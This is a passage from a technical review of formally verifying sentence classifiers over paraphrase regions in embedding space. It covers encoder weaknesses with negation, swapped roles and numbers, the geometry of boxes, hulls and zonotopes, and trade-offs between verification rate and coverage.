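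Automatic validity checks do worst on paraphrases selected to make a model fail. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 310 such pairs, which came from a search for rewordings that mislead a system for marking objects in images. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of everything it accepted was valid. Adding detailed instructions with examples, a cosine filter using a separate encoder and a check on punctuation and capitals raised the valid share of accepted paraphrases to 67%, but reduced the share of valid paraphrases accepted to 85%. Part of the shortfall is due to a strict standard, under which even a changed capital letter made a pair invalid. More seriously, the judge models accepted riddles, including one that replaced "the sauce" with a description of something on the plate that is neither main ingredient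 nor garnish.

Verification is more like this adversarial test than the ordinary ones, because a proof has to hold for every sentence in the set, including the strangest. A judge that is right about typical paraphrases can still wrongly accept the few sentences that determine whether a proof succeeds.

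## Which sentences an encoder places close together

If an encoder arranges sentences by something other than meaning, even a box drawn around perfect paraphrases can contain sentences with different meanings or miss other paraphrases. The arrangement depends mostly on the encoder's training.

### How encoders learn to place sentences

Encoders learn from pairs of related sentences. One sentence of a pair is the anchor q and the other is the positive p⁺. Training pulls these two together and pushes the anchor away from other sentences, the negatives p⁻. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give a common loss function for this, which for one anchor is

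−log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and the sum runs over the negatives. If the positive has a similarity of 0.8 and the only negative has 0.7, the loss is 0.64. Pushing the negative down to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.40.

In the basic version, the program uses the positives of other anchors as negatives, so no one has to write them. The negatives for "Are you a robot?" might be a caption about an aeroplane and a sentence about a bank, which an encoder can push away by recognising the topic alone. A sentence like "I am not a robot" rarely appears among random negatives, so the loss seldom penalises an encoder for placing it close to the anchor.

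The usual tests of encoders also give credit for a shared topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that the standard sentence-similarity scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives 0.2 to two sentences that share only a topic and 0.6 to two that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. The scale has no separate rule for negation, as in "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share their topic and nearly all their wording.

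### The locality assumption

Every region relies on a locality assumption. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) states this assumption as two claims, that similar sentences have nearby embeddings and that nearby embeddings belong to similar sentences. Regions miss paraphrases if the first claim fails and include sentences that are not paraphrases if the second does.

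Most experiments report cosines, while regions are defined by distances, but one determines the other when all embeddings have length 1. For two such vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

Casadio and colleagues filtered paraphrases with a cosine threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to a distance of √0.8, or about 0.894, between unit vectors. This is a generous limit, since unit vectors at right angles are only 1.414 apart. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of 0.283, which is a difference of about 0.014 in each coordinate when spread evenly over 400 coordinates.

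Nastase and Merlo tested whether the distance between vectors reflects differences in the information they hold. They compared three vectors for the same sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special marker token, and the vector of one random token. In two of their four models, Electra and DeBERTa, the average and marker vectors were almost at right angles, yet they gave similar accuracy on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together but performed very differently. These results show that two vectors can be far apart and still hold much the same information. They don't transfer directly to Sentence-BERT, because none of the models tested had been trained on sentence similarity and the test involved no paraphrases.

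### Negation

Encoders trained for similarity often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and negated the first sentence of each with a rule-based tool. People rated the pair "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1. The encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 gave this pair a cosine similarity of 0.88, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.96. For embeddings of unit length, these correspond to Euclidean distances of 0.49 for the paraphrase and 0.28 for the negation.

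Averaged over the encoders, the negation was closer in about 23% of cases when people had rated the original pair above 0.8, and in 51.57% when they had rated it between 0.6 and 0.8. Many pairs in the lower band differ in some important detail and arguably aren't paraphrases, so 23% is the fairer figure.

Encoders can place a sentence closer to its reversal than to a faithful paraphrase, probably because a negation usually changes one or two words while a free paraphrase changes most of them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured word overlap for 20 instructions and statements, dividing the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Sentences with a reversed meaning scored about 0.72 against the original, and faithful full rewrites about 0.06. Across nine encoder configurations, the reversal was closer to the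 original than the rewrite was in all 180 comparisons.

Frias also audited a deployed check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It used a cosine threshold of 0.6, as Casadio and colleagues did. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in his tests, all of which had a cosine of at least 0.832. One rewrite, which changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, had a cosine of 0.96.

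He then built 80 pairs to separate wording from meaning, with both faithful and reversed versions in close and distant wordings. When word overlap was equally high, the two best encoders gave a paraphrase a higher cosine than a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. These encoders register a reversal, but a change of wording usually moves the vector more. The encoder in the deployed check stayed near chance. The estimates are rough because each combination had only ten pairs.

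A region meant to cover free rephrasing can't rely on matching wording. If a ball around a sentence is large enough to include a rewrite that shares few of its words, it will also contain any reversal that lies closer to the sentence. A box can do somewhat better, because it excludes any reversal that falls outside the paraphrases' range in even one coordinate.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or an article at a random place in English and Dutch sentences. They measured the cosine between each altered sentence and its original, then compared the distributions for the two kinds of insertion. An overlap of 1 means that inserting "not" has the same effect on the cosines as inserting an article. The overlap was between 0.20 and 0.56 for the encoder LaBSE, depending on the texts, and at least 0.95 for MPNet on all texts.

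The MPNet result should be treated with caution. Some of its cosines were near −1, which would mean that adding one small word almost reversed the vector. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to word position, but such low cosines fit badly with other measurements. Truong and colleagues report that MPNet gives a cosine of 0.81 for "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax". Random insertion also produces ungrammatical sentences that no user would type.

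### Swapped roles

For the chatbot filter, a change in who does what is a bigger concern than negation, because "Are you not a robot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity and "Am I a robot?" doesn't. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes on 29 encoders. Its program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one element, and writes a new sentence from the result. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". The encoder should place the original closer to a paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered sentence. The researchers kept only alterations that a separate model classified, with over 90% confidence, as contradicting the original. Two annotators checked 200 of these and found a changed meaning in at least 98% of each sample.

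When roles were swapped, the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was, in 20.84% of cases. The figure was 29.17% for negation and 30.96% for antonyms. The program swaps elements at random, so it can produce absurd sentences, such as one about leaves eating a horse. These may be easier to tell apart from the original than a plausible swap like the one in "Am I a robot?"

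Wording also affected these scores. Li and colleagues used one set of paraphrases that share most of their words with the original and another that share far fewer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a slightly larger relative of the small encoder that Casadio and colleagues used, scored 0.92 on the first set and 0.56 on the second. LaBSE had the best score on the first set, 0.97, but fell to 0.54 on the second. LaBSE can evidently detect a small change of meaning when little else changes, which would also explain its good result with inserted words.

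Encoders may record whether a noun is the subject or the object without giving that role much influence on distance. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs a sentence's embedding from its subject, verb and object. For two encoders, ModernBERT and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the reconstruction explained at least 93% of the variation, even for nouns in roles they never had in the reconstruction model's training data. Some of that 93% must come from which nouns are present, regardless of role, so the figure doesn't show how strongly roles are encoded.

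### Changed numbers and distant wordings

In a medical question, a changed number can matter as much as a negation. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) give the example of blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110, which carry very different risks but can appear in nearly identical sentences. Their test uses 1,000 finance questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The encoder should place the question closer to the correct answer. Average accuracy across 13 encoders and 18 number formats was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM-L6, the small encoder that Casadio and colleagues used in their experiments, scored 50.6% on the original set.

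This task is harder than telling two numbers apart, because the encoder has to reflect that 20 is more than 15. An encoder could fail it and still give the two answers clearly different vectors. Frias's audit provides more direct evidence. Instructions with a changed quantity or unit nearly always scored a higher cosine than faithful rewrites, as did those with "must" weakened to "should". Both kinds of change were harder to catch than negation. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues swapped names, so their results don't show how far a change of drug name, for example, would move a question's vector.

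The first part of the locality assumption, that paraphrases lie close together, is weakest for short sentences with few words in common. The *PTEB* benchmark (2025) uses a language model to reword the test sentences each time it evaluates an encoder. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets, and the paper interprets this as a sign that encoders rely partly on word-level shortcuts. Long texts seemed less affected, but questions to a chatbot are usually short.

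No single distance separates paraphrases from other sentences for both close and distant wordings. For each encoder, Frias found the cosine threshold that best separated faithful from unfaithful versions, once for each kind of wording. The two thresholds differed by 0.11 to 0.56 across encoders, with a median difference of 0.26.

### Larger encoders and training on negation

Larger and newer encoders generally do better, though unevenly. In Cao's test, an encoder has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negation with antonyms. The older all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Eight newer encoders with up to 560 million parameters averaged 59%, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, built on a language model with seven billion parameters, reached 82%. But another encoder of about that size scored only 59%. Scale helped less with numbers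 in the tests by Deng and colleagues, where encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%.

A high rank on a general leaderboard does not guarantee good performance either. cde-small-v1 was the best small encoder in October 2024 on MTEB, a widely used collection of embedding benchmarks, but it came only about twentieth among the 29 encoders that Li and colleagues ranked.

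Larger encoders can also make verification harder. Casadio and colleagues verified fewer regions with the two GPT-based encoders they tried than with their much smaller Sentence-BERT model.

Training on negated sentences addresses the fault more directly. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negations and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They then trained MPNet further, with the hedged versions as positives and the negations as negatives. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The effects on broader tests were mixed:

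| Test | MPNet | After training on negation and hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking documents for queries that differ in negation | 8.10 | 40.56 |
| Classification | 65.07 | 69.74 |
| Similarity ratings | 80.28 | 77.49 |
| Clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |
| Retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 |

Random guessing would score 25 on the first test, because the encoder has to rank two documents correctly for both of two contrasting queries. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the documents the same way for both queries and always gets one wrong, which explains how MPNet could score below chance.

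The training treats "I will go to school" and "I will probably go to school" as a positive pair, so the encoder learns to notice negation but to overlook a loss of certainty, which is a problem for verification. Truong and colleagues also discarded any version that differed from the original by more than about ten words' worth of edits. The new training pairs therefore do little to bring together very different wordings of the same meaning, which is just as important for a paraphrase region.

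Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that best distinguish paraphrases from negations. Weights learned from 200 examples improved the eight newer encoders from 59% to 74% on the three-candidate test. Weights learned from simple negations added only about two points on that test. They also reduced the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. Cao recommends switching the weights off for tasks that depend on topic.

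Re-weighting the embedding coordinates can improve a cosine filter or a ball-shaped region, but not a box fitted to the paraphrases. Multiplying a coordinate by a positive weight scales the box and every embedding by the same factor along that coordinate, so any non-paraphrase inside the box stays inside.

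## Drawing a region around paraphrase embeddings

A sentence and its paraphrases give only a handful of embeddings, and the shape of the region determines which other vectors between and around them count as paraphrases. A tighter region excludes more embeddings of sentences that aren't paraphrases, but in a high-dimensional space it can be so thin that it contains no embeddings of sentences beyond those used to draw it.

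### Shapes and their costs

Let x₁, …, x_p be the embeddings of a sentence and its variants, each with m coordinates. These are the shapes in use:

| Region | Vectors it contains | Steps to construct |
|---|---|---|
| ε-cube around c | every coordinate lies within ε of the same coordinate of c | m |
| Ball of radius r around c | the straight-line distance to c is at most r | m |
| Box | coordinate j lies between a_j and b_j, the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among x₁, …, x_p | p × m |
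| Zonotope | c + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_k g_k, with every λ between −1 and 1 | m × k |
| Convex hull | λ₁x₁ + … + λ_p x_p, with every λ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1 | p^(m/2) |

The amounts of computation are given as growth rates. Those for the zonotope and the hull come from Casadio and colleagues. They give m for a box, which leaves out searching the p points for the bounds. The vectors g₁, …, g_k of a zonotope are its generators. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis.

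Cubes and balls need only one embedding and a radius, so their shape doesn't depend on the paraphrases. Papers often call both "ε-balls", which matters little in two dimensions, where a circle fills 79% of the square around it. In 30 dimensions, the cube's corners are 5.5 times as far from the centre as its faces, and the ball inside it fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume, so a proof for the ball covers almost none of the cube.

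Casadio and colleagues chose boxes because every verifier accepts them. They could have adapted their method to ellipsoids, which are stretched balls, but boxes are quicker to compute.

### Four points in the plane

Suppose a sentence and three paraphrases have the embeddings (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4). Both coordinates run from 1 to 4, so the box is a square with an area of 9. The hull is the four-sided figure with these points as its corners, and its area is 3. The other two-thirds of the box is mostly around its upper left and lower right corners, (1, 4) and (4, 1), where there are no paraphrases.

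An intruder at (2.2, 3.6) would fall in the empty upper left part of the box but outside the hull, whose edge from (2, 3) to (4, 4) has a height of only 3.1 at x = 2.2. Casadio and colleagues use three techniques to remove such intruders from a box, and the example shows the drawback of each.

### Shrinking, clustering and rotation

Shrinking moves one face of the box inwards until it has passed the intruder. For each coordinate, the algorithm takes the face nearer to the intruder and counts how many wanted sentences the move would cut off. It then makes the move that cuts off the fewest. Here, moving the left face past 2.2 would lose (1, 1) and (2, 3), while lowering the top face below 3.6 would lose only (4, 4), so the algorithm lowers the top face. The first cut always loses at least one wanted sentence, because every face of a new box touches at least one of the points. Casadio and colleagues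 shrank a box around a whole class of 3,400 sentences, but each loss would matter much more in a box around one sentence and six variants.

The face stops at a distance δ from the intruder, and Casadio and colleagues set δ to e⁻¹⁰⁰. Near 0.1, 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻¹⁷ apart, so adding δ to such a number leaves it unchanged. The intruder would then lie on the face, which by their definition belongs to the box. A larger δ would fix this, but verification can still fail if the gap is tiny. A classifier's scores change continuously, so if it classifies the intruder correctly, it gives the same answer at points very close by, including some in the box. The proof must then fail, even though the intruder no longer appears in the audit. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that variants of the intruder may remain inside the box and make it impossible to verify.

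Clustering replaces one large box with several smaller ones. The k-means algorithm divides the points into k groups to minimize the total squared distance between the points and their group's average. With two groups, the example has two equally good solutions. One separates (1, 1) from the rest, but the box around the other three points still contains the intruder. The other separates (4, 4), which leaves the intruder outside both boxes. The algorithm's starting point determines which solution it finds. Casadio and colleagues also say that clustering isn't guaranteed to remove unwanted sentences, and they combine it with shrinking.

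They divided the chatbot questions into 50 to 250 clusters. With 50, a cluster holds 68 questions on average, so its box covers questions that share a label but aren't all paraphrases of each other. The shrunk box around the whole class has about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the volume of the average box around a single question and its character-noise variants, but in 30 dimensions a modest difference in width has that effect. Cubes with these two volumes would have sides of 0.46 and 0.10. For the average cluster box, the side would be 0.29 with 50 clusters and 0.20 with 250.

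Rotation turns the axes to follow the data. Singular value decomposition factors X, the matrix with one embedding per row, as X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions and Σ contains the spread of the data along each. The rotated embeddings are the rows of XV. In the example, the new coordinates are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The four points run from 1.41 to 5.66 in the first and from −0.71 to 0.71 in the second. The new box has an area of 6 and still contains all four paraphrases, but it excludes the intruder, whose second coordinate is −0.99.

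This method doesn't always find the smallest box. If the embeddings are the four corners of a square centred on the origin, their variance is the same in every direction, so the method may return a box turned 45 degrees from the square, which has twice the area of a box aligned with the square's sides. The columns of V follow the directions of greatest variance only if the average embedding is subtracted first. Otherwise, the first column may mainly point from the origin towards the data.

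The ANTONIO tool computes one rotation for the whole dataset, and the classifier is then trained on the rotated embeddings. The axes therefore follow the directions in which sentences across the dataset differ, which may not be the directions in which the paraphrases of any one sentence vary.

### From 384 coordinates to 30

The encoder in Casadio and colleagues' ANTONIO paper produces embeddings with 384 coordinates, and the classifiers in the later paper take 30. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number by subtracting the average embedding μ from each embedding x and keeping the directions q₁, …, q₃₀ along which the data vary most. The new coordinates are q₁·(x − μ), …, q₃₀·(x − μ). The reduction is meant to speed up training and verification and to tighten the verifier's bounds.

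PCA already aligns the axes with the data. ANTONIO's flow chart places the rotation before the reduction. In that order, the rotation has no effect if both are fitted to the same data, except that it may reverse the sign of some coordinates. It can improve the boxes only if it is fitted to different points, such as those of the positive class alone.

A box in the reduced space imposes 30 conditions on the original embedding:

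a_j ≤ q_j·(x − μ) ≤ b_j, for j = 1, …, 30.

These values stay the same if we add to x any vector perpendicular to all 30 directions. There are 384 − 30 = 354 independent perpendicular directions, and the box doesn't limit how far x can move along any of them. If the encoder gives every embedding a length of 1, x cannot move arbitrarily far, but that limit comes from the encoder, not the paraphrases.

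In the plane, dropping the second rotated coordinate turns the box into an endless strip. The intruder's first coordinate, 4.10, lies between those of two paraphrases, 3.54 and 5.66, so the intruder is inside the region again. No convex region in the remaining coordinate can exclude it while keeping all four points. The proof remains valid because the classifier receives only the coordinates that the verifier uses. For the same reason, the classifier can't separate an intruder from a paraphrase if they differ only in the dropped directions.

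PCA keeps the directions in which embeddings vary most across the dataset. A change of topic moves an embedding a long way and probably survives the reduction, while a negation or a changed dose may depend on directions with little variance, which PCA discards. The usual tests might not reveal this loss. *Evaluating Unsupervised Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Pretrained Sentence Embeddings* (2024) applied PCA and several alternatives to embeddings from six encoders, and measured how well they preserved meaning by correlation with human similarity ratings. However, raters already give credit for a shared topic. A more relevant test for verification would compare paraphrases with sentences whose meaning is reversed, before and after the reduction.

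### A hull without its faces

Both papers by Casadio and colleagues reject convex hulls as computationally infeasible in many dimensions. One way of describing a hull, listing the flat faces that bound it, is indeed infeasible, because the number of faces can grow as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For all 3,400 chatbot questions in 30 dimensions, that is about 10⁵³ faces.

The same formula gives about five trillion for one question and six variants, but it describes the worst case for large numbers of points. Seven points in general position form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This simplex has only seven outer faces, and one with 17 points, the number in the later experiments, has only 17.

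A verifier doesn't need the faces anyway, because the hull's definition already describes it by its corners. Put the seven embeddings into the columns of a matrix P, so that every point of the hull is x = Pλ for some list of weights λ. The first layer of the classifier multiplies x by a matrix W and adds a vector b, and

W(Pλ) + b = (WP)λ + b.

Replacing W with WP gives a network with the same number of layers that takes the seven weights as its input. Proving that this network gives the right label for all permitted weights proves that the original network does so for every point in the hull. The calculation works equally well with 384 coordinates, because the number of weights depends only on the number of points. Huang and colleagues also defined their synonym hulls by their corner points.

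The weights must each be at least 0 and add up to 1. The last weight is 1 minus the sum of the others, so only six are inputs, and their sum is at most 1. Because the range allowed for each input depends on the others, the permitted set isn't a box, and a verifier has to accept a linear constraint on its inputs.

The standard form of a verification problem allows input sets other than boxes. In *VNN-COMP 2024 Report*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) specify the input set of a competition problem by a pre-condition, which need not be a box. The algorithms can also handle a hull. Marabou, one of the verifiers that Casadio and colleagues used, treats a problem as a set of constraints and builds on the simplex method, which is made for linear constraints. Verifiers such as αβ-CROWN calculate linear bounds on the output and look for the lowest value over the input set. A linear function reaches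 its lowest value over a hull at a corner, so the program only has to compare the values at the seven corners. But a particular version of a tool may still read only boxes, and ANTONIO writes only boxes into VNNLIB, the competition's query format.

For such tools, a few extra hidden units can turn a box into the permitted weights. Take six inputs u₁, …, u₆, each between 0 and 1, and set

λ₁ = u₁,
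λ_k = min(u_k, 1 − λ₁ − … − λ_{k−1}) for k = 2, …, 6,
λ₇ = 1 − λ₁ − … − λ₆.

Each weight equals its input or whatever remains of the total, whichever is less. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, and setting each u_k to the desired λ_k produces any permitted list of weights. The minimum of a and b equals a − max(a − b, 0), which takes one ordinary hidden unit to compute. The construction needs five such units, compared with 128 in the classifier, but they run in sequence and so add depth. A complete verifier that accepts only boxes can then check the exact hull, though an incomplete one may lose some precision in the added layers.

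Zonotopes are easier, because their weights already form a box. With the generators as the columns of a matrix G,

W(c + Gλ) + b = (WG)λ + (Wc + b),

so changing the weights and offsets of the first layer is enough. Casadio and colleagues write that the best complete verifiers don't support zonotopes, and expect that such support would improve their results. They could compare the shapes only in CORA, a less precise verifier, where proofs succeeded nearly twice as often for zonotopes as for rotated boxes. The substitution would let them run the same comparison in Marabou or αβ-CROWN without waiting for new features.

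Multiplying the two matrices before starting the verifier is best. Otherwise, interval bounds lose the dependence between the coordinates of x, as they did with the two hidden units in the earlier subtraction example.

### Tight regions contain almost nothing new

Hulls are therefore feasible, but a hull around a few paraphrases is not useful as a perturbation set. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so in a 30-dimensional space, a new embedding must satisfy at least 24 equations exactly to lie in their hull. In practice, this happens only by coincidence or when the embedding duplicates one of the seven. Similarly, a hull around two points in a plane is a line segment, which has no area.

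In their ANTONIO paper, Casadio and colleagues say that a hull around several sentences has a good chance of containing unseen ones, and illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing. The drawing has many more points than dimensions, while a real region is built from 7 or 17 points in 30 dimensions. Their later paper rejects fast algorithms that compute a smaller shape inside the hull, because that shape contains almost no sentence embeddings. The exact hull of a few paraphrases would also contain almost none.

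Collecting more paraphrases helps slowly. A theorem J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 shows that 60 points drawn in 30 dimensions from a continuous distribution symmetric about its centre are needed for their hull to have a one-half probability of containing that centre. The hull is less likely to contain other locations.

Zonotopes with few generators have the same problem. The simplest one around seven points is a slanted box built from the six edges that join the original to its variants. Its volume within those six dimensions is 720 times that of the hull, but it is also flat in the other 24. A box rotated separately for each sentence would be flat too, because seven points have no spread in 24 of the rotated directions.

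One fix is to thicken the hull by allowing x = Pλ + e, where each coordinate of e lies between −δ and δ. A verifier can handle this with 30 extra inputs. The thickness δ is as arbitrary as the radius of an ε-cube unless it is set using held-out paraphrases.

An ordinary box has thickness because its axes don't line up with the points. As long as the points differ in every coordinate, the box has some width in all 30 dimensions. The corners that looked wasteful in two dimensions make up almost all of its volume, and nearly every new paraphrase the box contains must lie in them.

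### The chance that a box contains a new paraphrase

Suppose that the seven embeddings and a new one are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In any one coordinate, the new value has a 1/8 chance of being the smallest of the eight and a 1/8 chance of being the largest. Otherwise it falls within the range of the other seven, which happens with probability 6/8, whatever the shape of the distribution.

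If the 30 coordinates are also independent of each other, the probability that all of them fall inside is

(6/8)³⁰ ≈ 0.0002.

A box around 17 points in 30 coordinates has a (16/18)³⁰ ≈ 0.03 chance of containing a new paraphrase, and raising that chance to one half would take 87 points. With all 384 coordinates, the chance for a box around seven points would be about 10⁻⁴⁸. Discarding 354 directions makes boxes much more likely to contain new paraphrases because a point has to fall within fewer ranges, but this also makes them worse at excluding non-paraphrases.

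Casadio and colleagues measured far higher coverage. Their boxes around seven versions of each chatbot question contained 47.67% of a test set of new variants, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

One possible reason is that the coordinates are correlated. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, a new point inside the range of one is also inside the range of the other, so the pair counts as a single condition. Seven points would give coverage of 47.67% if there were about 2.6 independent coordinates. PCA removes linear correlation over the whole dataset, but the variants of a single sentence can still be correlated. For instance, typing errors in "robot" might all move the embedding in roughly the same direction by different amounts.

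Overlap between the boxes offers another explanation. The coverage figure counts a variant as covered if it falls into any of the 3,400 boxes, including those of other questions. In the extreme case where all the questions have the same distribution of variants, a new variant has 3,400 chances. Even with independent coordinates, coverage could then be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.00018)³⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.46,

which is almost the measured value. The questions certainly aren't that similar, but templates produced many of them, so some overlap is likely.

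Repeated edits may also raise the figure. Deleting a word from "Are you a robot?" can give only four different sentences, and the test set was built by applying each kind of edit four times to every question. Some test variants are therefore probably identical to sentences used to draw the boxes.

These explanations have different consequences for a certificate. Correlation would mean that a box captures other ways of phrasing its own question. With overlap, a variant may be covered only because the dataset contains a similar question, which is little help for a question with no close neighbours. Removing duplicates and then checking each variant only against the box of its own original would distinguish the two explanations. If the variants are independent draws, this stricter coverage can't exceed 75% for seven points or 89% for 17, however strongly the coordinates are correlated, because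 any single coordinate already excludes the other 25% or 11%.

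## Region size: what can be proved and what is covered

A larger region contains more paraphrases, but also more points the classifier might get wrong, and a single misclassified point makes a proof impossible. Casadio and colleagues measured both effects on their two datasets, the questions about a chatbot's identity and the medical questions.

### The two measures

Let S₁, …, S_l be regions whose points should all belong to one class. Let v_i be 1 if the verifier proves that the classifier N assigns this class to every point of S_i, and 0 otherwise. Then

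verification rate = (v₁ + … + v_l) / l.

Coverage also requires a finite set T of embeddings of test paraphrases. It is the share of them that lie in at least one region:

coverage = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |T|.

Suppose a verifier succeeds on two of three regions, and four of ten test paraphrases lie in at least one of the regions. The verification rate is 67% and the coverage is 40%. But if all four paraphrases lie only in the unverified region, no certificate applies to them.

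An "unknown" result counts as 0, like a counterexample, so the verification rate depends on both the verifier and the classifier. Coverage, as defined here, depends on neither, so retraining the classifier can't change it.

All the regions in these experiments belong to the positive class, the questions that the filter should catch. A classifier that answered "yes" to every input would reach a verification rate of 100% on any regions, so the rate means little without the classifier's accuracy. Shrinking the regions can also raise the rate. Every region contains its original sentence, so the rate can't exceed the share of originals that N classifies correctly, and it approaches that share as the regions shrink to points.

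Some trade-off between what can be proved and what is covered is certain before any experiment. If S lies inside a larger region S′, a proof for S′ also holds for S, and S′ contains every test paraphrase that S contains. Enlarging a region therefore never makes a false property true and never reduces coverage. The experiments show how much provability is lost as coverage grows. They also compare regions of different shapes, where neither contains the other and one can in principle be better on both measures.

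### Cubes of two sizes

Casadio and colleagues trained a small classifier, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, five times on each dataset. Its average test accuracy was 93.57% on the chatbot questions and 94.49% on the medical ones. They drew an epsilon-cube around every positive training sentence, once with ε = 0.005 and once with ε = 0.05, and compared these cubes with the single shrunk box around the whole positive class. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

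| Regions | Chatbot: verified | Chatbot: coverage | Medical: verified | Medical: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One shrunk box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The paper's text differs from its tables in two places. It gives coverage of up to 48% for the larger cubes, but the table gives 38.47%. It also gives a verification rate of up to 99.60% for the smaller cubes with the baseline classifier, but that figure is for a robustly trained classifier.

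The small cubes are easy to verify but contain very few of the test variants, 10 of 11,209 on the medical data and 2,821 of 144,500 on the chatbot data. The chatbot figure is about one variant for each original question, and some of these may be sentences that an edit rule left unchanged because it found nothing to edit. In the ANTONIO paper, Casadio and colleagues had predicted that regions like these would be sound but useless.

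The single box contains about half of the chatbot variants, but ERAN can't prove that the classifier labels every point in it correctly. Boxes around clusters of questions did little better. With 50 to 250 clusters, ERAN verified at most 1.33% of the boxes for the chatbot questions and 4.08% for the medical ones.

A region's volume is a poor guide to how many sentences it holds. A cube with radius ε has sides of length 2ε, so its volume in 30 dimensions is (2ε)³⁰, which is 0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰ for the small cubes and 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰ for the large ones. The large cubes are ten times as wide and have 10³⁰ times the volume, but they contain only 20 times as many chatbot variants and about 320 times as many medical variants.

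The trade-off is less steep than ERAN's results suggest. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved the required property for 1.79% of the larger chatbot cubes and 37.96% of the larger medical cubes, compared with 0% and 5% for ERAN. The larger medical cubes, verified or not, together contain 28.49% of the variants.

Two radii are also too few to describe the trade-off. The verification rate for chatbot questions falls from 88.67% at a radius of 0.005 to almost nothing at 0.05. Casadio and colleagues don't report results for any radius in between, such as 0.02, which might keep useful levels of both verification and coverage.

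### Boxes with the same average volume

They chose the larger cubes as a comparison for boxes drawn around a sentence and its edited variants, because the average volumes are similar:

| Regions | Average volume | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Chatbot, boxes on word edits | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
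| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes on Polyjuice variants | 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

On the chatbot data, the boxes are easier to verify than the cubes and cover more variants. On the medical data, the boxes are much easier to verify but cover practically the same number of variants (3,222 against 3,194). The Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the volume of the cubes, but a cube of that volume would have sides only 19% longer.

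Casadio and colleagues conclude that the precision of a region's shape matters as well as its volume. This is plausible because a box can be long in the directions in which a sentence's variants differ and short in the others, while a cube extends equally far in all 30 dimensions. But the comparison doesn't establish it, because the largest boxes dominate an average volume. Suppose half of the word-edit boxes were cubes with sides of 0.103 and the other half cubes with sides of 0.05. The average volume would still be 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, since the smaller cubes contribute almost nothing to it. Yet the smaller cubes would be only half as wide as the ε = 0.05 cubes, and easier to verify for that reason alone.

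Real boxes probably vary widely in size, because some sentences change more than others when edited. The median volume or the average side length would give a fairer comparison. A stricter test would give each sentence a cube with the same volume as its own box.

The word-edit boxes also fill a tiny part of the space, together about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the smallest box around the training data. (The paper prints this number as a percentage, but it is a fraction.) The new sentences are light edits of the originals, so they lie close to the originals, and any region drawn there will contain many of them. The word-edit boxes contain up to 47.67% of them, which Casadio and colleagues find encouraging for such a small volume, but the ε = 0.05 cubes fill even less of the space and still contain 38.47%.

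### Training on the worst points

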